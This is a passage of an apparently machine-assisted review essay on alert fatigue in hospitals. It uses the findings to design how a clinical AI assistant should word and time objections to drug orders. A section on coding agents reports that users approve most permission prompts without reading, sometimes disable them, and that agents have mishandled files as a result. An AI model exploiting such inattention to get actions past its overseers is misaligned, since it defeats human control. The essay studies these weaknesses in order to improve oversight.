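Some warnings at the Mayo Clinic came at the wrong time. One told physicians to check a patient's home medications, but it appeared if they opened that part of the record before the pharmacist had finished with it. Physicians overrode it 99% of the time. A suicide-risk alert was based on diagnoses such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list, whatever the reason for admission, and nurses overrode it 98% of the time. A warning can also become a nuisance without anyone changing it. Overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply around the time the clinic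 ended universal masking, although a technical review found no fault in the alert's logic.

Samal and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that an overridden alert can still be useful. Their alert appeared when the physician opened the patient's chart, usually too early to decide on a prescription. Physicians overrode or postponed about three-quarters of the alerts. Their most common reasons for overriding were that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. Yet in the randomised trial, 49.9% of patients whose physicians saw the alerts received treatment in line with the recommendation, compared with 34.6% of patients whose physicians did not. Blood pressure also improved more in the alert group. Many physicians had evidently dismissed the alert and later acted on its advice.

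The same alert apparently led to four mistaken prescriptions. It came with a medication order already selected, and one patient later noticed a drug on her list that she had never taken. A hospital that measured only whether clinicians accepted the alert would have counted those four prescriptions as successes and many of the useful overrides as failures.

### How staff adapt

In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. The doctors said they missed some alerts entirely and dismissed others without reading further once they recognised their title or colour. Many found this an efficient way to work and did not feel fatigued by alerts they could dismiss this way. They found alerts that took effort to understand more tiring.

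The interviews support both explanations of fatigue. The doctors minded the number of alerts only when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or arrived together, which fits the overload explanation. Several also described becoming desensitized, and one said that the habit of clicking through alerts could return after a period of greater care.

Rank also influenced how the doctors responded. Some clicked through warnings automatically when someone had told them to order the drug. The warning then reached the person typing the order, who had little say in it, rather than the person who had made the decision. The doctors also paid less attention to alerts sent to a whole team, because they expected someone else to respond. An assistant that detects a consultant's mistake should therefore try to tell the consultant, even if a resident is entering the order.

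Staff sometimes respond to frequent warnings by turning them off. Shaw, Shaw and Janes (2026), in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, reviewed 67 studies of patches, wristbands and similar devices that track patients' vital signs. Of the 48 studies that looked at alerting, 30 reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore alarms, and staff in some hospitals deliberately disabled or avoided them because nurses had been unable to keep up with them in the past.

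The reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies, so these counts show how common the complaint is, not how large the problem is. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, say that hospitals should treat monitor alarms and on-screen alerts separately because they have different sources and require different responses from staff. But disabling either kind means that staff lose the correct warnings as well. Of the 39 studies that examined early recognition of deterioration, 33 found that wearable monitors helped, so disabling an alarm can be a real loss for patients.

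### Approval prompts in coding agents

Software developers have a similar problem with coding agents, AI systems that write code, edit files and run commands. Many agents ask for permission before they act, so the developer has to spot a rare dangerous action among many harmless ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. These permission prompts differ from objections because the agent isn't suggesting that the developer has made a mistake.

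Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of prompts asking permission to run a command. Like an override rate, this figure doesn't measure how carefully people read, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one prompt, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

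This is more direct evidence of inattention than any of the hospital override rates, because only dangerous commands were counted. Desensitization would produce this decline, but tiredness could also explain it. The testers who had seen 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic published the results when it announced an automated replacement for the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

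Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% did this. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%), and heavier use of agents did not explain the difference. The survey relies on developers' own accounts and can't establish cause, but it gives little reason to expect that warning people about the danger will make them read more carefully.

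People may also become more lenient over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers' approval rates for agent-written code rose by about nine percentage points. The rise was similar for three agents, which suggests that the reviewers had changed. But all three agents may have improved, and the comparison involved few reviewers.

Some developers turn the prompts off, like the hospital staff who disabled alarms. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking for permission, and 31 involved prompts that did not make clear what a command would do. For example, an agent might ask for permission to run a setup script without showing its contents.

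### Comparing the remedies

Removing bad warnings is the best-supported remedy, but a lower override rate afterward doesn't necessarily mean that people are paying more attention to the warnings that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could fall that much even if pharmacists responded to the remaining alerts as before. Suppose they accept 70 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 500 that they always override. They now accept 70 of 500, so the override rate is 86%. The hospital has still saved them 500 interruptions, but to know whether they are paying more attention, it would have to compare their responses to the remaining alerts before and after the change.

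A clean-up can start with a few alerts. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts caused nearly half of all overrides, but the hospital could not simply delete them all because some existed to meet regulatory requirements. Shaw and colleagues report that hospitals sometimes eliminated more than 90% of alerts from wearable monitors by adjusting thresholds, averaging readings, or waiting until an abnormal reading persisted. Staff then found the systems easier to use and less tiring.

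**Tiering** reserves interruptions for the most serious warnings, but the evidence for it is less direct. The Alabama system halted the order for every allergy warning, and clinicians overrode the serious ones almost as often as the rest. The Australian doctors judged an alert's importance partly by how hard it was to dismiss, so requiring extra steps only for serious errors might help. But they missed quiet alerts more often, and one said that a distinctive colour stops working once it has appeared 20 times in a day.

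Coding agents can also ask about a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may have more preferences about how to approach a task than about single commands. Deciding even further ahead does not necessarily help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that users wrote in advance blocked fewer overreaching actions than asking about each action did.

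Tailoring warnings to a person's role makes sense, but none of these studies tested it. The Mayo Clinic's medication alert interrupted physicians when the pharmacist still had work to do, and some physicians in the blood pressure trial replied that they were not the patient's regular doctor. In New York, nurse practitioners accepted drug warnings about four times as often as physicians, although both groups accepted fewer than 1% of them. Newton and colleagues suggest letting clinicians personalise their alerts, but say researchers still need to test this. Physicians might use the option to hide the warnings they most need.

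**Filtering by machine learning** has worked well in coding, but results in hospitals are weaker. Anthropic's automated filter blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in an experiment, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved and let through six that they had caught. In hospitals, Shaw and colleagues found studies that used AI to discard unreliable readings and reduce false alarms, but many of these studies had small or unbalanced datasets.

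### What a filter can hide

A filter that removes false warnings will usually remove some correct ones too. The checker in the earlier example raises 18 correct and 49 false warnings per 1,000 orders. If a filter hid 90% of the false warnings and 10% of the correct ones, about 16 correct and 5 false warnings would remain, and the positive predictive value would rise from 27% to 77%.

Whether a filter leads physicians to correct more errors depends on how they respond to the warnings that remain. If they previously heeded 20% of correct warnings, they need to heed just over 22% of the remaining correct ones to correct as many errors as before. If they previously heeded 60%, they need to heed about 67%. A filter is therefore safest where people ignore most warnings, because they would have ignored most of the ones it removes. Even if physicians correct more errors overall, the filter may hide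 a warning that would have saved a particular patient.

Suppressing warnings may hide errors that follow a pattern. Masud and colleagues estimate that a hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of allergy warnings because the patient has had the drug before. The higher figure includes warnings for every patient who has ever received the drug. In about 18% of all warnings, the patient had received it only before the hospital recorded the allergy, so that earlier dose may have caused the reaction. The lower figure excludes these warnings, but even a dose given after the allergy was recorded does not prove that the patient tolerated the drug.

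Whether people accept a warning is as poor a training signal for a filter as it is for an assistant. At the Alabama hospital, a filter that learned to predict overrides would hide warnings about life-threatening reactions almost as often as those about itching. For coding agents, Salerno and colleagues similarly advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue. Developers should instead train the filter on expert judgments of whether each warning was correct, and have experts regularly check a random sample of the warnings it hides.

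A successful filter could also create the opposite problem, automation bias. Newton and colleagues point out that clinicians may start to accept AI warnings automatically if most are right. In the example, about five false warnings per 1,000 orders would still reach the physician.

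## Wording, timing and evidence in an objection

The wording of a warning affects both *a*, the chance that a physician corrects a wrong order, and *b*, the chance that a physician wrongly changes a sound one. More forceful wording will probably raise both. A good objection has to persuade a physician whose order is wrong, and also help a physician whose order is sound to see quickly why the warning doesn't apply.

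Most advice on wording comes from human teams in aviation and medicine. Experiments with machines cover some of the same choices, but most test software that offers advice rather than software that tells professionals they may be wrong.

### Scripts for speaking up

CUS (concerned, uncomfortable, safety issue) gives staff three statements of rising strength. According to AHRQ's *Tool*, a teaching page on the technique, the speaker first states a concern, then explains why they are uncomfortable and, if that doesn't resolve the conflict, says there is a safety issue. If nobody acknowledges it, someone should notify a supervisor. In AHRQ's example, a nurse on a labour ward says she is concerned and gives the patient's vital signs. She then says she is uncomfortable with the late decelerations (drops in the baby's heart rate that lag behind the contractions), and finally that the patient's safety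 is at risk.

PACE has four steps: probe, alert, challenge and emergency. A tutorial from WFSA, the world federation of anaesthesiologists' societies, describes both PACE and CUS, gives "scared" as the third word of CUS, and credits United Airlines with creating CUS for its crews. In the tutorial's example, a first-year resident is about to help an experienced surgeon repair a hernia on the patient's right side and notices a mark on the left. Following PACE, the resident might ask which side they are operating on (probe), point out that the mark and the notes don't match (alert), and say they should not start before checking the scan (challenge). *Twelve Tips for running in-situ simulation during a Coronavirus pandemic* calls the last step "emergency action", which here would mean stopping the operation.

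With these scripts, a nervous junior doesn't have to invent a sentence, and the listener can tell how serious the concern is. The American Hospital Association's *CUS* says everyone in an organisation should be able to recognise the key words. But the guides give no evidence that these words work better than others, and trials of speaking-up training have had mixed results.

An AI assistant can copy the steps more easily than the words. When an experienced nurse says she is uncomfortable, her colleagues learn something because they know what it takes to worry her. The same sentence from an assistant gives the physician no information about the patient, so the assistant should state only the reason for the concern. Signal words can also lose their effect through overuse. A nurse might say "this is a safety issue" a few times a year, whereas software could print it fifty times a day.

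### Hints and commands in the cockpit

Junior staff often soften a challenge by making it indirect or tentative, which linguists call *mitigation*. Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, studied how pilots do this. They gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines descriptions of eight incidents in which a colleague had made an error. In one, the colleague was flying towards thunderstorms. The pilots wrote down exactly what they would say, and the researchers sorted their requests into six types.

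| Type of request | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Points to a problem or goal without naming an action | "That return at 25 miles looks mean." |
| Preference | Gives an opinion about the best action | "I think it would be wise to turn left or right." |
| Query | Asks the listener to choose an action | "Which direction would you like to deviate?" |
| Crew suggestion | Proposes something the crew could do | "Let's go around the weather." |
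| Crew obligation statement | States what the crew needs to do | "I think we need to deviate right about now." |
| Command | Tells the listener what to do | "Turn 30° right." |

Captains mostly used commands, while first officers, who rank below them, mostly used hints. Both became more direct as the danger increased. Commands rose from 47% of captains' requests in low-risk incidents to 63% in high-risk ones, and crew obligation statements rose from 4% to 16% of first officers' requests. Even in high-risk incidents, first officers used hints most often. A smaller comparison with 31 women pilots found the same difference between ranks, so gender did not explain it. Among 376 European pilots the gap between ranks was narrower, and in one group first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk was high.

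Hints can work better than their reputation suggests. In *Research Doesn't Back Conclusions*, a 1999 letter in the Los Angeles Times, researchers responded to a newspaper article that had concluded from their study that co-pilots were too timid. They explained that "You are 15 knots too slow" counts as a hint because it states a problem and only implies what to do about it. A captain who hears it will often speed up. They added that they had studied only pilots' first reactions, so their results could not show that co-pilots would keep hinting if the captain ignored them.

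In a further study, 63 pilots rated how effective each type of request would be if a colleague said it to them. Captains rated crew obligation statements, preferences and hints from first officers as more effective than commands or requests for permission. Both ranks rated crew obligation statements above commands, even when the risk was high. Adding a reason made a request seem more effective without making it seem less direct. Fischer reports in *Variation in Crew Communication* that first officers justified 83% of their commands.

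These ratings partly measure politeness, because Fischer and Orasanu defined an effective request as one that suited the problem and kept a good atmosphere in the crew. A command that saved the aircraft but annoyed the captain would be rated lower. The pilots were also judging sentences on paper. The results are decent evidence that a junior crew member can name the action and give a reason without causing offence, but they don't establish which wording prevents the most accidents.

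Hints are more likely to fail when the listener has to work out both the problem and the solution. In the hospital discharge simulation described earlier, Barlow and colleagues had the nurse, Mary, hint either politely and wordily or abruptly. Neither version asked the team to cancel the ambulance. Afterwards, teams that heard the polite version mentioned more things that had helped them take in the message than things that had hindered them (150 against 106), while teams that heard the abrupt version mentioned fewer that had helped than hindered (135 against 155). Because the polite version also contained more information, the comparison can't separate the effects of courtesy and detail.

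"Arthritis patients take methotrexate once a week" is a hint in Fischer and Orasanu's sense. A rheumatologist would probably understand it at once, but a tired resident entering the order for someone else might not. If the assistant adds "please change the order to once weekly, or record the cancer diagnosis," the message takes a second or two longer to read, but the reader doesn't have to guess what the assistant is asking for.

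### From reporting facts to arguing for a decision

A junior can report every relevant fact and still not object. In a simulation described in *Facing hierarchy* (Garber, Posner and colleagues, 2022), eight obstetrics residents in Canada each cared for a woman in labour whose baby's heart tracing called for an urgent caesarean. A more senior resident played the supervising physician, with secret instructions to do nothing. The researchers identified three strategies from interviews afterwards.

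Residents who used *messaging* reported the clinical information without trying to change the decision. One felt that describing the tracing was enough, and trusted that the supervisor had good reasons to wait. Those who used an *interpretive* strategy chose and framed the facts so that the supervisor would reach the right conclusion without being told it. One tried to increase the urgency while avoiding explicit phrases like "this baby might die". Those who used an *advocative* strategy argued openly for the caesarean, and sometimes started moving towards it without the supervisor's support. One resident explained, "I couldn't watch a baby die."

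The residents also found ways to cope with being ignored. Those who had only reported the facts told themselves that the decision, and so the responsibility, was the supervisor's. One who had tried and failed to persuade a supervisor reasoned that operating half an hour later would probably have made no difference. Residents who argued openly often looked for allies among the nurses and other colleagues.

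The study can't show which strategy works best, because it involved eight people and the supervisor was scripted to resist. But designers can use the distinction it makes. An assistant that displays "methotrexate 7.5 mg daily; rheumatoid arthritis; usual dose weekly" is messaging. It gives the facts without saying that anything is wrong, and a busy physician may mistake the message for a summary.

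The interpretive strategy is a poor model for an assistant. Residents used it to avoid seeming to distrust a superior who could affect their careers, a problem the assistant doesn't have. If software selects facts to steer a physician towards a conclusion it doesn't state, the physician can't easily judge that conclusion or notice what is missing. The assistant should say that it thinks the order is wrong and include any fact that points the other way. This is advocacy, but it stops short of what some residents contemplated because the assistant leaves the decision to the physician.

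### The methotrexate warning at four strengths

The invented messages below follow the steps of PACE. Each one includes the suspected error, the evidence, the likely harm, what remains uncertain and a specific action.

| Step | Situation | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The record lists arthritis, but recent specialist notes may be missing. | Is this daily methotrexate for her rheumatoid arthritis? The label's arthritis dose is 7.5 mg once weekly, and mistaken daily use has killed patients. Recent oncology notes may be missing from this record. Please confirm the diagnosis or change the order to once weekly. |
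| Alert | The physician's note from today gives arthritis as the reason for the drug. | This order may say daily where you meant weekly. Today's note gives rheumatoid arthritis as the reason, and the label's dose for that is once weekly. Daily doses would total 52.5 mg a week and could damage her bone marrow. A cancer regimen could explain the order, but the record shows no cancer. Please change it to once weekly or add the diagnosis. |
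| Challenge | Complete oncology records have arrived and show no cancer. The physician is about to sign. | Daily methotrexate appears to be wrong for this patient. Her note says arthritis, which calls for a weekly dose, and her full records show no cancer. Daily use could cause fatal bone marrow suppression. Only a diagnosis made today would explain this order. Please change it to 7.5 mg once weekly before signing. |
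| Emergency | The patient has taken five daily doses, and her white cell count is falling. | Please hold today's methotrexate. She has taken 37.5 mg in five days for arthritis, instead of 7.5 mg in a week. Her white cell count has fallen since Monday, which may mean life-threatening bone marrow suppression. The fall could have another cause, but another dose could make it worse. Please repeat the blood count urgently. |

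Under CUS, a speaker moves up a step when the previous one has failed. Here, the assistant moves up only when it has stronger evidence or there is less time to act. Otherwise, stronger wording would pressure the physician without giving them more reason to think the order is wrong.

The first sentence of each message can stand alone because many clinicians won't read the rest. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 US clinicians work through complex cases with a language model. In 70% of encounters, the clinicians scanned its replies for a drug name, a number or a sign that their plan was acceptable, and often stopped once they found it. One physician who had already chosen an antibiotic plan asked the model only about dosing and dismissed the alternative treatments in its reply. The sample was small. The clinicians had also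 asked for the information, so an unrequested warning may get even less attention.

### What experiments with machines suggest about content

The best evidence for naming a specific action comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They asked 228 US critical-care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six difficult sepsis cases. Physicians randomly saw either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. An expert panel had already rated every possible choice.

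Physicians who saw a single recommendation made an optimal choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those who saw only what to avoid. Many in the second group said they would rather be told what to do. Always following the recommendation would have been optimal in only 31.8% of decisions, so the physicians were not just obeying. When the advice was poor, they often chose something close to it but better. Some wrote that it had made them think harder about the patient.

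None of the three formats did significantly better than no advice (47.1%), so this is evidence about how to present advice, not whether to give it. Physicians chose the exact treatment a recommendation named in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. They received the advice before they had decided, so it was not an objection. Still, a warning worded only as "avoid daily methotrexate" has the same gap as the weakest format.

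Reasons and sources make advice more persuasive, including when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with citations. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own. The table covers the cases in which either the physician or the AI was right and the other was wrong.

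| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept their own answer | 34.8% | 92.0% |

If the citations caused these differences, a supportive-looking one would add about 43 percentage points to *a* and 57 to *b*. If wrongly changing an order does as much harm as missing an error, such a citation would be worth including only in warnings that are more than about 57% likely to be right. If wrongly changing an order does a fifth as much harm, that threshold falls to about 21%. But Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, and the second row is based on only 48 decisions. The AI was right more often when its citations seemed supportive, so taking the citations into account was sensible.

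*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises more encouraging work on sources by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while sources could help them reject its wrong answers. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) also notes that an explanation can increase reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. These findings are compatible with Chanda's if a source helps people when it visibly fails to support the answer and misleads them when it seems to support a wrong one.

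Methotrexate is an example of the second case. The label supports "once weekly for arthritis" whether or not this patient also has lymphoma, so even a mistaken warning would have a genuine citation. The assistant should therefore cite its sources for both the diagnosis and the dosing rule. A physician who sees "diagnosis from a clinic letter dated March" can tell that the assistant hasn't seen yesterday's biopsy.

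Expressing doubt seems to have the opposite effect to giving reasons. *Is That Clear?* cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model that expressed uncertainty in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but". In a warning, such wording might protect some sound orders (a lower *b*) but also let more errors through (a lower *a*). A percentage may not help much, since the clinicians Rahdari and colleagues studied disliked probabilistic language. The sample warnings instead include the fact that could prove them wrong. A physician can check whether oncology notes are missing, but can't do much with "83% confident". Including the fact may work better, but that is an untested guess.

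It is less clear whether an objection should be a question or a statement. In Barlow and colleagues' survey about imagined corrections, doctors felt more uncomfortable with the abrupt version (4.87 out of 7) than with the polite one (3.76). But the abrupt version was a statement and the polite one was a question, so the difference could be due to tone, form or both. *Is That Clear?* reports that questions designed to make people reason about a model's answers helped them spot flawed claims, but an objection is about the physician's own decision. If the assistant asks a question, it has to ask for a particular fact, such as the diagnosis, because "are you sure?" gives the physician nothing to check.

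### When to speak, and in front of whom

Advice can help whether it comes before or after a professional's own judgment. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion. In Chanda's study, physicians committed to an answer before receiving advice, then corrected 110 mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

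An objection has to be a second opinion, because it responds to a decision someone has made. The designer can still choose whether the assistant objects when the physician selects "daily", when they sign the order, or later. A warning at selection may interrupt someone who is about to fix the mistake. The blood-pressure alert discussed earlier came too soon. A warning after signing may come when the patient has already left with the wrong instructions. Signing is a reasonable default, since the order is then complete but nobody has acted on it.

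The case for a private warning rests on evidence from human teams. Some of the Swiss oncology staff and one of Garber's residents worried that a public challenge would shake the patient's confidence. An audience can also silence the person being corrected. Nurses in the survey by Barlow and colleagues said they would be more likely to stay silent in front of others if a senior doctor corrected them than if a junior one did (3.21 against 2.42 out of 7). Doctors expected to respond regardless of who was watching. But every scenario had an audience, either the patient or the team, so the survey did not compare public correction with private correction.

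A message on the physician's own screen avoids most of this, but a spoken warning doesn't. The clinicians in the study by Rahdari and colleagues also found voice systems disruptive. Privacy matters less as harm becomes more imminent. If a nurse is about to hand over the sixth tablet of the day, the warning has to reach the nurse too.

### Speaking for a junior who disagrees

An assistant could also raise a concern on behalf of a resident or nurse who is afraid to. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with 96 people in South Korea, split into 24 online groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group was asked to choose a team leader or a contractor. The instructions gave seniors a reason to prefer the safe option and juniors a reason to prefer a bolder one. The seniors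 would also decide whether the junior received a bonus.

Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, an AI based on GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments every eight messages, usually as gentle questions. In the other half, it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know that the AI's comments could come from the junior.

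Juniors rated their psychological safety at 3.17 out of 7 with the hidden channel and 4.25 without any AI, although the researchers had expected the channel to make them feel safer. They also felt more marginalised and less influential with it. Juniors whose groups heard only the AI's own counterarguments felt about as safe as they did without AI, and were more satisfied with the outcome. Across the study, groups still chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time.

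Interviews suggest why the channel backfired. Some seniors said they had ignored the AI because it was an AI. That did no harm when the argument was the AI's own, but when a junior had written it, the junior watched the group dismiss their view without knowing whose it was. Such remarks may overstate how little people listen to machines. *Annie, Are You Okay?* mentions an experiment in which radiologists thought less of identical advice when it was labelled as AI, yet relied on it just as much.

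Juniors also worried about authorship. One complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal, and others feared that it would change their meaning. Another asked who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision. In a hospital, authorship would also matter to the patient. If a nurse has seen the patient deteriorate and software reports this as its own view, the physician won't know there is a witness to question.

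Lee and colleagues present the hidden channel as a trade-off between participation and safety, but the gain in participation is doubtful. Juniors sent no more messages with it. They typed somewhat more, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors used the channel, and the tasks had no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of AI would help a group catch a mistake.

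The machine could also supply evidence and leave the junior to raise the concern. This is closer to the ventilator study of 180 intensive-care staff, in which the higher-performing teams tended to speak up right after consulting the machine. People in those teams spoke up less often than chance would predict after getting information from a colleague (z = −2.06). Bienefeld and colleagues suggested that staff might fear blame less when speaking on behalf of an AI, but their study was observational and did not measure fear of blame. Staff who already doubted the treatment may have checked the ventilator before saying so.

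For the methotrexate order, the assistant could show the resident the dosing rule and the recorded diagnosis, and offer a draft message to the senior physician. Lee and colleagues recommend letting people preview, edit and approve anything an AI posts for them. The resident would keep control of the wording, and the physician would know whom to ask. But a resident who is too frightened to send the draft would stay silent, so the assistant should also be able to raise a serious concern with the physician in its own name.

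## Whether people change their decisions when a machine disagrees

A physician can respond well to an objection by correcting a wrong order or by keeping a sound one, so studies of disagreement between people and machines need a success rate for each. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a person decides, sees the AI's advice and decides again. Researchers then sort each disagreement into one of four groups.

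| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps their own answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Person wrong, AI right** | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| **Person right, AI wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

*Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch when they are wrong and the AI is right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. In the threshold rule for interruptions, the first rate is *a* and the second is 1 − *b*. Neither rate includes cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because someone who keeps their answer in those cases may have ignored the AI.

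Two groups can accept a machine's objections at the same rate but differ greatly in how well they judge them. Suppose physicians on two wards each receive 100 objections, of which 70 are right, and each ward accepts 60. Physicians on the first ward accept 58 right objections and 2 wrong ones. They also reject the other 28 wrong ones, so 86 orders end up correct. Physicians on the second ward accept 42 right objections and 18 wrong ones, so only 54 orders end up correct. The second ward accepts 60% of both right and wrong objections, which is no better than accepting 60 at random would be on average.

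For decisions about amounts, such as doses, researchers often calculate the *weight of advice*, which is (final − initial) / (advice − initial). If a physician plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 200, and the physician settles on 130, the weight is 0.3. Like an acceptance rate, it measures how far the advice moved someone but not whether the decision improved.

### Telling good advice from bad

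Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, used ten sets of experimental data to calculate how often people changed their answers when an AI disagreed with them. The data covered more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI correctly disagreed, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it wrongly disagreed, they kept their own answer 80% of the time.

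The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, so people would have been right that often if they had always accepted its answer, and in about 38% if they had always ignored it. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that they ended up right in about 52%. The advice helped, but because people were reluctant to change their minds, they missed about two-fifths of what they would have gained by always accepting the AI's answer.

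Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate two reasons for this. Let *h* be the share of correct advice that people follow and *f* the share of wrong advice they follow. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle.

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

The first number, *d′*, measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, and is zero if they can't. The second, *c*, measures their general reluctance to take advice, and is positive if they tend to reject it. (This *c* is unrelated to the *c* used for interruptions.) The average rates of 34% and 20% give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, so people were poor judges of the advice and reluctant to use it.

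More forceful wording would probably reduce only the reluctance. To improve *d′*, an assistant has to give the physician something to check. Explanations alone may not be enough, since *d′* did not consistently improve in the four datasets that included versions where the AI explained its answer.

These rates also affect when an assistant should interrupt. If *a* is 0.34, *b* is 0.2 and the original example's other values stay the same, the threshold for interrupting rises from about 5% to about 13%. The new figure is only an illustration, because most of the tasks did not involve prescribing.

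### Clinicians reading images of the ear

Clinicians can be much more willing to accept an AI's view than Berger's averages suggest. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 clinicians diagnose 100 eardrum images without help, then diagnose them again three months later with an AI's diagnosis beside each image. The main task was to choose between two kinds of middle-ear disease or neither, and the AI was correct on 95 of the 100 images.

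The first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. In 395 of those (79.2%), the clinician's second diagnosis matched the AI's.

| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Accepted the AI's view when they had differed | Correct after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors (3) | 78.7% | 89.7% | 65.8% | 42.3% |
| Senior residents (5) | 65.0% | 93.8% | 84.0% | 46.7% |
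| Junior residents (5) | 54.4% | 86.6% | 79.7% | 16.7% |

In Yi and colleagues' study, clinicians adopted the AI's answer in about 85% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong. They kept a correct diagnosis in about 70% of the cases where the AI was wrong. Both rates are estimated from the study's counts, because the paper does not report them.

The raw acceptance rates exaggerate how much more the professors resisted the AI than the senior residents did. The professors made fewer initial mistakes, so the AI was right in only about 80% of its disagreements with them, compared with about 90% for the residents. When the AI was right, professors adopted its view about 78% of the time, senior residents a little over 90% and junior residents about 83%. The professors still look more reluctant than the senior residents, and they ended up less accurate.

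With AI support, clinicians corrected 384 of their initial errors but misdiagnosed 46 images they had previously diagnosed correctly. Disagreement from the AI can't explain most of these new errors, because in 33 of the 46 cases the AI had agreed with the clinician's original, correct diagnosis. Presumably the clinicians read the same image differently three months later. The same inconsistency, or three more months of experience, could account for some of the 384 corrections, since everyone did the session without AI first.

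Yi and colleagues tested clinicians on images rather than in live care. The clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each image and could not examine the patient. The researchers excluded every image on which two experts disagreed, which probably removed the hardest cases. The AI's diagnosis was on the screen before clinicians made their second diagnosis, whereas an objection to a drug order comes just after the physician has decided, when they may be more inclined to defend the decision.

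### Unsafe advice in intensive care

Physicians are good at rejecting a machine's advice when it is badly wrong. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues had 38 intensive-care physicians treat six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient was a mannequin with a monitor, a chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a blood-pressure drug, saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation, and chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six unsafe, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

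The physicians then said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the recommended doses automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe recommendations is 92% if it includes cases where physicians asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably also have led to the machine being stopped.

The physicians were much better at telling safe advice from unsafe advice than Berger's participants were at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, most likely because the unsafe doses were extreme. The physicians also had no other patients to attend to and no time limit. A mistaken objection to daily methotrexate would look far more reasonable than a huge overdose.

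For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then tried three times to change the physician's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept their original decision. Most had rightly stopped the unsafe dose, so the nurse was usually arguing for giving it, and the result doesn't show that doctors ignore nurses. The two who changed their minds, both junior, went from stopping an unsafe dose to allowing it.

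The 19 physicians whose eye movements were tracked looked at the AI's screen more often when its recommendation was unsafe than when it was safe, but they did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more often. A physician who receives an objection may not go back to the record either, so the assistant should put the relevant facts in the message.

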